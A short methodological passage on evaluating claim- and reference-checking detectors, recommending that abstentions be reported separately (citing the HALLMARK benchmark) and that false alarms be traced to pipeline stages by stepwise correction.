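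Evaluations should report abstentions separately, because how they are handled can change every other figure. In *HALLMARK*, the main scores exclude "uncertain" verdicts from language models, while a reference-checking program counts its own abstentions as "valid". A detector that abstains on hard cases could score well when abstentions are excluded and still leave reviewers with many undecided answers.

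An evaluation should also report which stage of the pipeline caused each false alarm or missed error in a random sample. To find the stage, the evaluator corrects the pipeline one step at a time, first restoring the claim's full wording, then supplying the right evidence, then fixing the rule that turns a verdict into a flag. The first correction that produces the right result identifies the stage. If missing evidence accounts for 30 of 100 sampled false alarms, the 95% interval for its share is 21% to 40%. This is enough to show that better search could remove a substantial part of the false alarms, but not that missing evidence causes more of them than a stage responsible for 25.
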